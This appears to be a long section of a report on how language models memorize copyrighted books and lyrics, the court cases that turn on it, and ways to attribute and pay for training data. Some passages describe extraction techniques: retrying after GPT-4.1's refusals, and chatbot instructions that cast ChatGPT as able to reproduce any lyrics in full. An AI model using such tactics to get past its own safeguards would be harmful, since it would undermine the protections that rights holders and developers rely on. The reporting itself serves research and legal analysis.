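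Their scoring was strict. A program found every run of words that the output and the book shared in the same order. It joined runs separated by no more than two words, discarded any result shorter than 20 words, joined the remainder across gaps of up to ten words, and discarded anything shorter than 100. The score, *near-verbatim recall*, is the number of matching words left divided by the length of the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

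| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 percent | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 percent | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 percent | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 percent | 821 words | $1.37 |

Even the smallest share, 4 percent, is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. Given the odds above, none of these passages could be a coincidence.

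The table does not show how much text can be extracted from a typical book, and it does not rank the models. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had already memorized heavily, and they mainly reported the run that recovered the most. Even so, most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. Extraction of one novel, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step on all four models. They recovered more than 94 percent of only four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The settings also differed between models, so a higher number does not mean that a model memorized more. All four models date from 2025 and have since been succeeded by newer ones, which may have memorized more or less and may be harder to extract text from.

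The strict scoring also left out much text that readers would connect with the books. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene with the right characters, the same dark wood and a pale figure stepping out of the trees. No passage matched for 100 words, so the scene scored zero. Ahmed and colleagues saw thousands of words of such text from all four models. This text may well depend on the novel, and a court could find that it takes protected expression, but the verbatim test cannot show how the model came to write it.

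### Why a failed extraction proves little

A successful extraction shows that the text is in the weights, but a failed one does not show that it is absent. In the main experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 always refused to continue at some point in the first chapter. They recovered more text when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. The extra text must already have been in the weights during the main experiment, so the first result reflected the model's refusals as much as its memorization.

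Chance can hide memorization too. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 throughout a 50-token passage, it will produce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts. A researcher who tries 100 times will fail to extract it about three times in five. Longer passages are even harder to extract, because every extra token lowers the probability. Ahmed and colleagues therefore asked for each book a little at a time.

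For an open model, an investigator can avoid this problem by calculating $p_z$, but only for the prompts and passages they think to check. For a closed model, a search that finds nothing shows only that the prompts and budget used did not extract the text, and it sets no upper limit on what the model has memorized.

*How courts should treat AI models memorization of some content* (2025), an article on the legal news site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, proposes that plaintiffs should have to prove memorization of a specific work by showing an infringing output, and that the general likelihood that every model memorizes something should not be enough. This is a reasonable rule for the burden of proof, since memorization varies so much between books. But it would leave authors without a remedy for memorized text they cannot extract, and a developer could reduce its liability by making extraction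 harder without removing anything from the weights.

### How much the weights can hold

A model can store almost all of one novel, but its weights are too small to store the rest of its training data as completely, so better extraction methods could not recover all of it.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated the limit on how much a model can memorize by training models on random strings. These strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Suppose a string takes 100 bits to specify, but someone with the trained model needs only 30 bits of extra information to write it down. The model then stores the other 70. Adding up the stored bits for every string in the dataset gives the total the model has memorized.

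As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This ratio stayed roughly the same across hundreds of models, from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. On real text, models memorized until they reached capacity. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, they stored less about each example and relied more on general patterns.

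Llama 3.1 70B is almost 50 times as large as the biggest model in the study, so applying the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to it gives only a rough sense of scale. Its 70 billion parameters would hold 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than a fiftieth of a bit for each token. If we assume that unfamiliar prose takes about 3 bits per token to store, the weights could hold 84 billion tokens, or 0.6 percent of the training data, with no room left for anything else the model learned.

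Llama cannot have copied most of its training documents in a recoverable form. It mainly keeps what those documents have in common with others. Any claim that an output derives from one of these documents has to rest on something other than copying.

The same arithmetic does not help a developer accused of copying one book. The Harry Potter novel runs to about 100,000 tokens, so on these assumptions it would need about 300,000 bits, which is the capacity of 83,000 parameters, or roughly one part in 840,000 of the model. A developer can truthfully say that the weights are far too small to contain the training data even if they contain the novel. The average is a poor guide to any one book because text that appears many times in the training data takes up most of the model's memory, and a famous book appears in many copies, extracts and quotations.

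### Why accurate models memorize rare examples

Repetition explains why a model memorizes a bestseller, but not why it would memorize something that appeared only once in its training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) argues that for some kinds of data, the most accurate learner has to memorize such examples, so this memorization may not be a defect that better training would remove.

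His argument is about classification. Imagine a program learning to name birds from a million labeled photographs. A few kinds of picture are common, such as a robin on a lawn, and a great many are rare, such as a particular seabird in its winter plumage seen from below. Suppose 300,000 kinds appear exactly once in the training set and 100,000 appear exactly twice. The Good–Turing formula, a standard statistical estimate, puts the combined share of the once-seen kinds among future photographs at

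$$\frac{2 \times 100{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 20 \text{ percent}$$

Each such kind is very rare, but there are so many of them that they make up a fifth of what the program will meet. If nothing about the common birds helps with these, the program can get them right only by remembering the single photograph it saw of each. Feldman's theorem makes the price exact. A learner's expected error is at least

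$$\text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{number of once-seen examples it gets wrong})$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once. In the example, $\tau_1$ is 20 percent divided by 300,000, or about two in three million. Ignoring one such photograph costs almost nothing, and ignoring all of them costs 20 points of accuracy.

The learner also can't distinguish useful single examples from useless ones. A lone photograph may show a kind of bird that will appear again, or it may be blurred and mislabeled. Fitting every such example gives the best accuracy, so an accurate learner memorizes useless examples along with useful ones.

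In 2020, Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested whether memorizing training images helps image classifiers label new ones. They trained thousands of classifiers on random subsets of the data and scored each training image by how much including it raised the chance that a classifier would label that same image correctly. Removing the high-scoring images and retraining reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random. Zhang later applied the same measure to language models.

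How far this applies to language models is less certain. Feldman's learner has unlimited capacity, but Llama doesn't, so it can't keep every rare example even if each one would help. A model can also remember what an example says without remembering its wording. It may learn from one web page that a certain village is in Slovenia, and answer correctly because of that page alone, without being able to reproduce a sentence of it. The answer then depends entirely on one source, but no extraction test would find that source and no copyright claim could follow, because the model kept only a fact. The argument still casts doubt on the common assumption that a model that generalizes well must have stopped relying on individual documents. On rare subjects, a model may answer new questions well because it relies on them.

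### Whether the weights contain a copy

The technical findings don't settle where copying has occurred in the legal sense. If a developer trains a model on a novel and the model can print it, the developer may have made copies in the training collection, the outputs and the weights. The weights matter most to both sides because a developer can filter outputs, but a copy in the weights is distributed with the model. Stanford Law School's *AI's Memorization Crisis* notes that if judges decided that a model contains copies, plaintiffs could ask for those copies to be destroyed, and the developer might have to retrain from scratch on licensed material.

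Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, says he is unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only "a set of instructions" for making one on request. He has represented Meta, Stability AI and Anthropic in copyright lawsuits, though according to Lemley and Cooper he was not working for any clients as of July 2026. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They think this result is unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law.

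This test would make the answer depend on the book. Grok 3 produced 70 percent of a Harry Potter novel for $8.16, with no safeguard blocking it, so that case looks straightforward. But the same experiments extracted very little of most other books. The answer would also depend on what counts as the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's weights plainly encoded nearly all of the novel, but users of the ordinary product could not have got it just by asking. If a court looks at the product, better safeguards can mean that a model no longer counts as a copy, even though its weights haven't changed.

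*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* argues that users play a central part in any copying, since they start the generation, choose how specific the prompt is and decide how much of the text to supply. The familiar comparison is to a video recorder, whose maker does not copy the films that people record. On his blog, The Laboratorium (2024), Grimmelmann rejects the comparison because a recorder copies any broadcast equally well, while a model is better at producing some outputs than others. If the model reproduces one novel but not another of similar length from the same sort of prompt, the difference must come from the weights.

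#### The Munich rulings

A German court has gone furthest in treating the weights as a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favor on November 11, 2025 (*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*).

GEMA's lawyers switched off web search, asked ChatGPT questions such as what the lyrics of a given song were, and got back recognizable versions. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data. The court reasoned, as the researchers do, that the lyrics were too long and complex for chance to explain the match. The test is slightly weaker because, in some sessions, the lawyers used custom chatbots whose instructions described ChatGPT as an expert that could reproduce any song's lyrics correctly and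 in full.

OpenAI replied that users can provoke almost any output. To demonstrate, it gave the chatbot thirteen small puzzles, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six, and asked it to join the answers. The result contained lines from two of the songs. The court accepted that users can provoke outputs this way but found that the demonstration helped GEMA. The puzzles supplied almost every word, whereas GEMA's questions contained little more than a title, so the rest of the text had to come from the model.

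The court held that fixing a work in any physical form reproduces it if people can then perceive the work, even indirectly. An MP3 file counts, although it discards much of the original sound. The court compared the lyrics in the weights to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file, and held that no one has to identify a separate record of the lyrics inside the model. On this reasoning, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that training keeps no record of sources. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court applied Germany's text and data mining exception only to assembling the training data, not to training itself.

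The judgment's account of memorization is open to attack. The court describes memorization as training data being taken completely into the parameters, but later says it is enough that the model can generate sequences that recognizably reproduce the lyrics. The outputs in the case were altered versions, some with errors. Recognizability is a much looser test than the 50-token match, so a model that has learned a song's theme and style but little of its text could more easily meet it.

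On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, a US company whose program generates songs, and forbade it to store six musical works in Germany in the form of model parameters. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again reasoned that a model has copied a work if the original can be retrieved from it, which contradicts the High Court's ruling in London on Stable Diffusion.

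The evidence in the Suno case is harder to interpret than the lyrics were. GEMA's side wrote prompts containing each song's original words, title and style, but no melody. They entered the identical prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and four times for "Mambo No. 5". Each prompt returned two recordings, and GEMA says it chose the ones that showed the infringement most clearly. For a long verbatim text, hundreds of attempts would not matter, because with a chance of one in 10<sup>39</sup> per attempt, a coincidental match would still be negligibly likely. But a melody written to fit given words in a given style has fewer ways to differ, and the closest of the 352 recordings for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" will resemble the original more than a typical one does. It should be compared with the closest of 352 recordings from a program that had never trained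 on the song.

Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the OpenAI case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. On the day of the Suno judgment, laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that the OpenAI appeal was still undecided and that the Suno ruling could also be appealed.

#### The American cases

US courts have not yet had to decide whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training a language model on books can be fair use, a defense that excuses some copying. A judge who accepts that defense does not need to decide whether the model contains a copy.

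In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the trained models retained compressed copies of the authors' books, but still held that the training was fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their work, and Anthropic had added filters to prevent that. The case continued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The company agreed to settle those claims for $1.5 billion, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

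In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), from a site that campaigns for authors, reports that he found Meta's use highly transformative but ruled on a record with no evidence of market harm. The evidence before him showed that Llama would print no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract the text. This fits the results of Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, who found almost none of the lead plaintiff's *Sandman Slim* in the same family of models that had memorized so much of Harry Potter. The evidence about outputs would have looked very different if J.K. Rowling had been the plaintiff. Ahmed and colleagues make a similar point about both cases, where neither group of authors showed substantial extraction of its own books.

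The *Kadrey* plaintiffs have since asked the judge for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The part of the case still before him concerns file sharing. Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, explains that Meta used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also upload pieces of it to others, and now defends those uploads as part of the same fair use. On October 19, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to identify everyone who decided to download the pirated collections, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Nine days later, Chhabria took over three newer lawsuits by authors against Meta, PayAuthors reports in *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits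 against Meta* (2026).

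## Counterfactual dependence and shares of credit

Most of what a language model writes doesn't reproduce anyone's text, so extraction can't connect it to a source. To show that such an output still derives from a particular source, one has to argue that the model would have answered differently without it. If the source's owner wants payment, one also has to work out how much of the answer the source accounts for. Both questions concern models that nobody has trained, and they get harder when several sources could have taught the model the same thing.

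### Removing one source or many

Let $f(T)$ again be some measured behavior of models trained on a set of documents $T$. The *leave-one-out effect* of a source $s$ is the change when the developer removes $s$ alone and retrains:

$$\Delta(s) = f(T) - f(T \setminus \{s\})$$

The *group effect* of a set of sources $G$ is the change when the developer removes all of them at once:

$$\Delta(G) = f(T) - f(T \setminus G)$$

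The group effect need not equal the sum of the leave-one-out effects. When sources duplicate one another, as the websites that carry *Pride and Prejudice* do, the sum is too small. The sum can also be too large when the model needs several sources together. Suppose a reader could learn from one page that Ana's father is the mayor of a small town, and from another the mayor's name. The model needs both pages to name Ana's father, so removing either one has the same effect as removing both, and the sum counts that effect twice.

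Suppose a hundred web pages state a fact, and a model learns it if at least 20 of them are in its training data. Let $f$ be 1 if the model knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Removing any one page leaves 99, so each page's leave-one-out effect is 0, and the hundred effects add up to 0. Removing all the pages loses the fact, so the group effect is 1. The model knows the fact until more than 80 pages are removed. In real models, the probability of the right answer rises gradually as more pages state the fact, but redundant pages hide one another's effects in the same way.

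Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested how well single effects predict group effects in models small enough to retrain. They assembled groups of similar training examples, removed one group at a time, retrained from scratch and recorded the change in loss on test data. The usual prediction adds up an estimate of each example's own effect, which researchers calculate from gradients without retraining. Heo and colleagues added a term for every pair of examples in the group:

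$$\text{predicted change in loss} = \sum_{i \in G} a_i + \frac{1}{2N^2} \sum_{i \in G} \sum_{j \in G} \kappa_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the estimated effect of removing example $i$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The number $\kappa_{ij}$ is positive if examples $i$ and $j$ push the model towards similar changes on the test data, and negative if they push it in opposite directions. For a group of 1,000 examples, the first sum has 1,000 terms and the second has a million, so interactions matter more in larger groups.

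Heo and colleagues ran the test on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image classifier. The plain sum ranked the groups well on handwritten digits but hardly better than chance on the harder combinations. Adding the pair terms raised the rank correlation with the real retraining results in every combination, by as much as 0.67. They chose groups of similar examples on purpose, because researchers already knew that sums fail on such groups. The gap is probably smaller for random groups.

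In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 13,534 of about 270,000 examples. When they picked the examples with the best individual scores, the model solved 19 percent of a set of simple math problems, compared with 47 percent for a random selection of the same size and 53 percent for selection with the pair terms. They attribute the poor result from individual scores to redundancy, since the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another.

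### The same data, a different model

Training twice on the same data produces two different models, because the initial weights and the order of the documents are random. If one model is trained with a source and another without it, a difference between them may therefore be due to this randomness rather than the source.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a random draw from all the models that the data could produce. They define the influence of a source as a difference between two distributions:

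$$\text{influence}(s) = D\left(P_T,\; P_{T \setminus s}\right)$$

Here $P_T$ is the distribution of some measurement, such as the probability of a certain answer, over many models trained on $T$, and $D$ is a chosen way to compare distributions. If $D$ is the difference between the two distributions' averages, the influence is the leave-one-out effect defined above. But $D$ can also be the difference in variance, or the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far one set of models' results would have to move to match the other's.

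The choice of measure matters when a source changes how much models vary. Suppose every model trained with a certain page answers a question correctly half the time. Without the page, half the models always answer correctly and the other half never do. The average is 50 percent either way, so the page has no influence on the average. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5, because each model's accuracy moves from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder version of this in a small regression problem. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

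Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that removing one example changes the result far less than random variation between training runs does, so even a perfect attribution method would predict a single retraining poorly. This would explain why earlier researchers found that attribution methods predict leave-one-out retraining badly, which some had blamed on the methods. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a shift of $d$ standard deviations requires about $16/d^2$ runs with the source and as many without it. A shift of half a standard deviation requires 64 of each, and a shift of one hundredth requires 160,000. A single document among billions would usually shift the result by much less than that, so its leave-one-out effect has a definite value but would take too many runs to measure by retraining.

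Averaging over runs also changes the question from what caused one model's output to what a training set tends to produce. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims about one event, such as that David's smoking caused his cancer. The distributional definition supports general claims, but an author who complains about ChatGPT is complaining about one model from one run. An engineer with unlimited resources could repeat that run with the same random numbers and leave out only the author's book. But, as with the limerick about the dishwasher, the exact wording of many answers would change whichever document the engineer removed.

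### More causes than the outcome needed

Philosophers and lawyers studied cases like the hundred pages long before language models existed. They call an outcome *overdetermined* if more causes were present than it needed.

Courts commonly ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews cases where this *but-for test* fails. If an arsonist drops a match just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down, neither is a but-for cause of the fire. By the same test, none of the hundred pages caused the model to know the fact, although the hundred together did.

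The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set") to handle such cases. An event is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. Each of the hundred pages counts as a cause, because it and 19 others are enough, while those 19 alone are not.

Halpern objects that nobody has properly defined "enough". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots and kills her before the poison acts. Drinking the poisoned tea seems enough to cause her death, so Claire's poisoning would count as a cause. Wright answers that the conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, and Halpern asks where such additions should stop. The same problem arises in training, because twenty pages are enough only for a model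 that has learned English from millions of other documents. A sufficient set would have to include many of those documents too.

The computer scientists Halpern and Judea Pearl begin with an explicit list of variables and equations. Here, there is one variable for each page and an equation under which the model can state the fact if at least 20 pages are present. In their original definition, an event can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under suitably different circumstances. If 80 of the other pages had been missing, each of the remaining 20 would have been essential, so every page is again a cause.

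Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it allows other variables to be held only at the values they actually had. All hundred pages were actually present, and removing one while the others stay in place does not lose the fact, so no single page is a cause. Losing the fact requires removing at least 81 pages, so each set of 81 pages is a cause, and a single page is only part of a cause. There are more than 100 billion billion such sets.

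These definitions lead to different conclusions about the pages even though they agree on the result of every possible retraining, so no experiment can settle which one to use.

A record of the training order might help. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's would have smashed the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though her rock broke it. Halpern adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw. Suppose an engineer's log shows that a model learned the fact from the first 20 pages it trained on, and that the other 80 barely changed the weights because the model already predicted them well. Holding that fixed, each of the first 20 pages is a cause by itself, and the others are not causes. Real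 training is messier, since a model can forget something and learn it again, as happened with the email addresses that Borkar and colleagues tracked.

Lawyers also separate causes from background conditions. A forest fire needs oxygen, but people don't normally call oxygen the cause. In Halpern's framework, anything the analyst takes as given cannot be a cause. We could take the documents that taught the model English as given and consider only the pages that state the fact as possible causes. That is a reasonable choice, but whoever wrote the English documents could reasonably object.

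### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. If at least $N$ other changes are needed before an outcome depends on an event, the event's *degree of responsibility* is $1/(N+1)$. When a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. Similarly, a developer would have to remove 80 other pages before the fact depended on any one page, so each page's degree of responsibility is 1/81.

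These numbers are not shares, because they don't have to add up to 1. The hundred pages' responsibilities add up to 100/81, or about 1.23, and in a 6–5 vote each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1, for a total of 6. A page's responsibility measures how close the outcome came to depending on that page.

The degree of responsibility also depends on the threshold, and nobody knows the threshold for any real fact. Chockler and Halpern handle this kind of uncertainty by averaging over the possibilities, and they call the result the *degree of blame*. If the threshold is equally likely to be 20 or 60 pages, the degree of blame is the average of 1/81 and 1/41, or about 0.018.

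### The Shapley value

Payment requires numbers that add up to the total. The best-known way to get them is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what a group of people earn together. Imagine the participants joining one at a time, in random order. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total rises when they join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

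Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ participants and $v(S)$ is what the group $S$ achieves by itself. The bracket is what $i$ adds to $S$, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ joined before $i$.

For the hundred pages, the sum is easy to work out. In any order, the fact appears when the 20th page joins, and that page gets all the credit. Each page is equally likely to be 20th, so each has a Shapley value of 1/100. The threshold makes no difference to this result:

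| Pages needed to learn the fact | Leave-one-out effect of a page | Its degree of responsibility | Its Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| 20 | 0 | 1/81 | 1/100 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1/100 |

The Shapley value gives a page that the model could easily have done without the same credit as a page that it needed. That may be fair, since all the pages in each row are alike. But the Shapley value can't show whether an answer depended on a page, and the leave-one-out effect can't be used to divide credit.

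#### Pages and owners

Now suppose that one company owns 81 of the pages and another owns 19, and that each company licenses all its pages or none. If we treat the two companies as the participants, their Shapley values are 1 and 0, because the model learns the fact only when the larger company's pages are added, whichever company joins first. If we instead add up the values of the individual pages, the companies get 0.81 and 0.19.

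| | One page | Company with 81 pages | Company with 19 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cause under the but-for test | No | Yes | No |
| Cause under the NESS test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/81 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/100 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of its pages' Shapley values | 1/100 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The result also depends heavily on who owns which pages. If the larger company sells one page to the smaller one, each company's pages are enough to teach the fact, and each company gets half the credit. If it instead sells its 81 pages to 81 different people, the smaller company's value rises from 0 to 19/82, or about 0.23. Neither sale would change the training data or the model.

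Halpern discusses a similar court case, in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. The second defendant's discharge is a cause if the first defendant controls a valve and could have released an intermediate amount, but not if the first can only turn a switch on or off. Likewise, the company with 19 pages is a cause of the model's knowledge only if the larger company could have licensed some of its pages and withheld the rest.

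#### Testing the axioms

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes Shapley values for dividing revenue among copyright owners, and explains the four axioms behind them. The values must add up to the total (*efficiency*). Participants who contribute the same must get the same (*symmetry*), and a participant who contributes nothing must get nothing (the *null player* axiom). If the total is the sum of two amounts, each participant's value must be the sum of their values for those amounts (*linearity*). The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. Whether it is the right rule for training data depends on whether the axioms are reasonable there.

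To apply efficiency, we have to decide what the total covers. So far we have divided the credit only among the pages that state the fact. Suppose we add the rest of the training data as one more participant, since the model could not read the pages at all without it. The model gains the fact when this participant joins after at least 20 pages, which happens in 81 of 101 equally likely positions. The rest of the training data then gets about 80 percent of the credit, and each page's share falls from 0.01 to about 0.002.

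The symmetry axiom ignores who wrote something first. If a reporter discovered a fact and 99 websites copied her story, all 100 pages contribute equally to training, and she gets one percent of the credit. If she posted 99 more copies herself, she would own 100 of the 199 pages and, counted page by page, get about half the credit. A payment scheme that rewards authorship has to merge the copies and assign them to the author before calculating shares, and Shapley's axioms provide no way to do that.

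Linearity is useful for royalties because a company can add up an owner's values over a month of outputs. But the shares depend on the scale of measurement, even though the division on each scale satisfies every axiom. Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.001 if it trained on neither of two sources, 0.1 with only the first, 0.01 with only the second, and 0.5 with both. The Shapley shares are 59 and 41 percent if measured by probability, and 69 and 31 percent if measured by log probability, the usual quantity in training.

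An exact calculation is also impractical because it needs a model for every possible combination of owners. With 22 owners, that means about 4 million training runs, most of them on much less data than a real product would use. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024), which aims to divide profits between artists and AI developers, acknowledges that the calculation scales badly and that outsiders have no access to the training of large models. It adapts a method from software that explains a finished model's predictions. This avoids retraining, but the results may not match what retraining would show.

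### Order and feedback

Shapley's formula averages over every order in which participants could join, so that none benefits from its place in line, and $v(S)$ depends only on who has joined. In real training, the result also depends on the order in which the model sees the documents. The formula still applies if we define $v(S)$ as an average over training runs, but then a share describes an average run rather than the one that produced the model. If that model learned a fact from the first 20 pages it saw and nothing from the rest, all hundred pages still get equal shares.

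The problem grows when a model's behavior determines its later training data, as it does in reinforcement learning. Suppose that early in training a chatbot writes a joke, gets a high score and begins to joke more often. Its later replies, which also become training data, then contain more jokes. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two questions about a single training example. We could ask how the chatbot would differ if we deleted the first joke but kept the later replies as they were, which Rege calls *replay*, or if we deleted it and let the chatbot write new replies. Replay misses everything the joke caused through later data. Rege gives an example in which one approach gives a positive effect and the other a negative one, and proves that no amount of replay can, in general, recover the answer to the second question.

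He concludes that anyone calculating attribution must first choose what to remove, what happens to the later data, and which result to measure. An early chatbot reply may have mattered mainly because of what it led the model to write next. The same applies to a human document that shaped such replies, so a test that keeps the later training data fixed can understate the document's influence.

### Paying by traced contribution

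Music companies have a practical reason to want shares of credit, since they already pay royalties to many owners. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, worked out when a company that sells AI-generated music should pay creators according to attribution scores. They trace outputs to a creator's whole catalog because the creator gets paid. A catalog's true contribution is the effect of leaving it out of training. The company can only estimate this effect, and it offers each creator a fixed fee plus a royalty that depends on the estimate.

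The key quantity is how well the estimate $\hat{a}$ tracks the true contribution $a^*$:

$$I = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{a}, a^*)}{\text{Var}(\hat{a})}$$

When the errors are random, $I$ runs from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. Creators dislike unpredictable income, so a company that pays by score has to raise the fixed fee to make up for the risk. A company that cares only about profit would therefore pay no royalty, even if its scores were perfect, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the company, an auditor or a regulator also wants payment to follow contribution. The best royalty rate is then $I/\alpha$, capped at 1, where $\alpha$ measures how much the creator dislikes risk.

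To test current attribution scores, they fine-tuned a music generator, Stable Audio Open, on 22 artists' catalogs. They then trained 22 more versions, each without one catalog, and compared the measured effects of these removals on 200 generated pieces with the scores from two attribution methods. For 6 of the 22 artists, one method's scores tended to fall as the true contribution rose. The two methods ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000, so a company would pay very different amounts depending on which one it used. At most one artist's scores were precise enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee, and none were at a typical level of risk aversion ($\alpha = 2$). In a second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that generates musical notes instead of sound, no artist's scores were precise enough.

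The typical artist's signal was about a twentieth as strong as the noise. At $\alpha = 2$, that gives a royalty rate of about 2.4 percent of the revenue credited to the catalog. Zhang and colleagues estimate that scores would need a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher to deliver half of the possible benefit, and the rate would then be about 25 percent. Speed is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can attribute a generated image in milliseconds.

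Better scores would not solve the problem of the hundred pages. Zhang and colleagues measure each catalog's true contribution by leaving it out. If two guitarists play in nearly the same style, leaving out either one changes little, so even perfect scores would give both little credit. Their contract can still pay such artists through the fixed fee, which has to be high enough to persuade them to take part, but the royalty would go mostly to artists whom nobody else could replace.

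Creators can also manipulate royalties if they report their own scores, by making the scores look steadier than they are and so appearing less risky. Zhang and colleagues show that no contract of this form can deter such misreporting, and recommend that the company calculate the scores under outside supervision.

### Paying for recorded inputs

A company can avoid some of these problems by logging which works the user feeds in. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, built a generator called MixAudio that takes recordings instead of text prompts. For each instrument, the user supplies a short clip to set its sound and playing style. The user can also supply the rest of an existing track as backing, to set the harmony. The system logs every recording and where in the piece it was used.

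To check that the recorded inputs shape the music, the researchers replaced one at a time and generated the music again. When they changed the clip, the music's similarity in timbre to the new clip rose from 0.63 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 between the original music and its own clip, while the harmony still followed the backing. When they changed the backing, the harmony's correlation with the new backing rose from 0.00 to 0.21, the same as the original music had with its own. Like removing a retrieved page from a chatbot's prompt, this test needs no retraining.

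The record leaves out whatever the model learned in training, so Kim and colleagues also looked for copies of training recordings that the user had not supplied. They compared 994 generated parts with the training collection and listened to the closest matches. Only one part reproduced a recording whose owner was missing from the record. That recording reappeared in all eight further attempts with the same inputs, but in none of eight attempts without the backing. Another 31 parts matched second copies of the user's own clip, whose owner was already in the record. The number of missing owners may be higher, because listeners heard only the parts the software flagged, and the search left out bass, drums and vocals. The listeners were also three of the paper's authors.

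A record of this kind can show that a guitarist's clip gave a new song its guitar sound, and it gives a clear basis for paying her. It can't show what the thousands of other recordings in the training collection contributed. Kim and colleagues suggest that companies could disclose which works they trained on, so that payment for training could be settled separately.

### Paying for use

A developer can pay the owners of the works it trains on without tracing any outputs. It can license each work at an agreed price, or put a fixed share of its revenue into a pool that the owners divide by an agreed rule, such as the number of works each owns or their sales elsewhere. It needs only a reliable list of what it trained on. The *Bartz* settlement didn't require anyone to show which of Claude's answers came from the authors' books.

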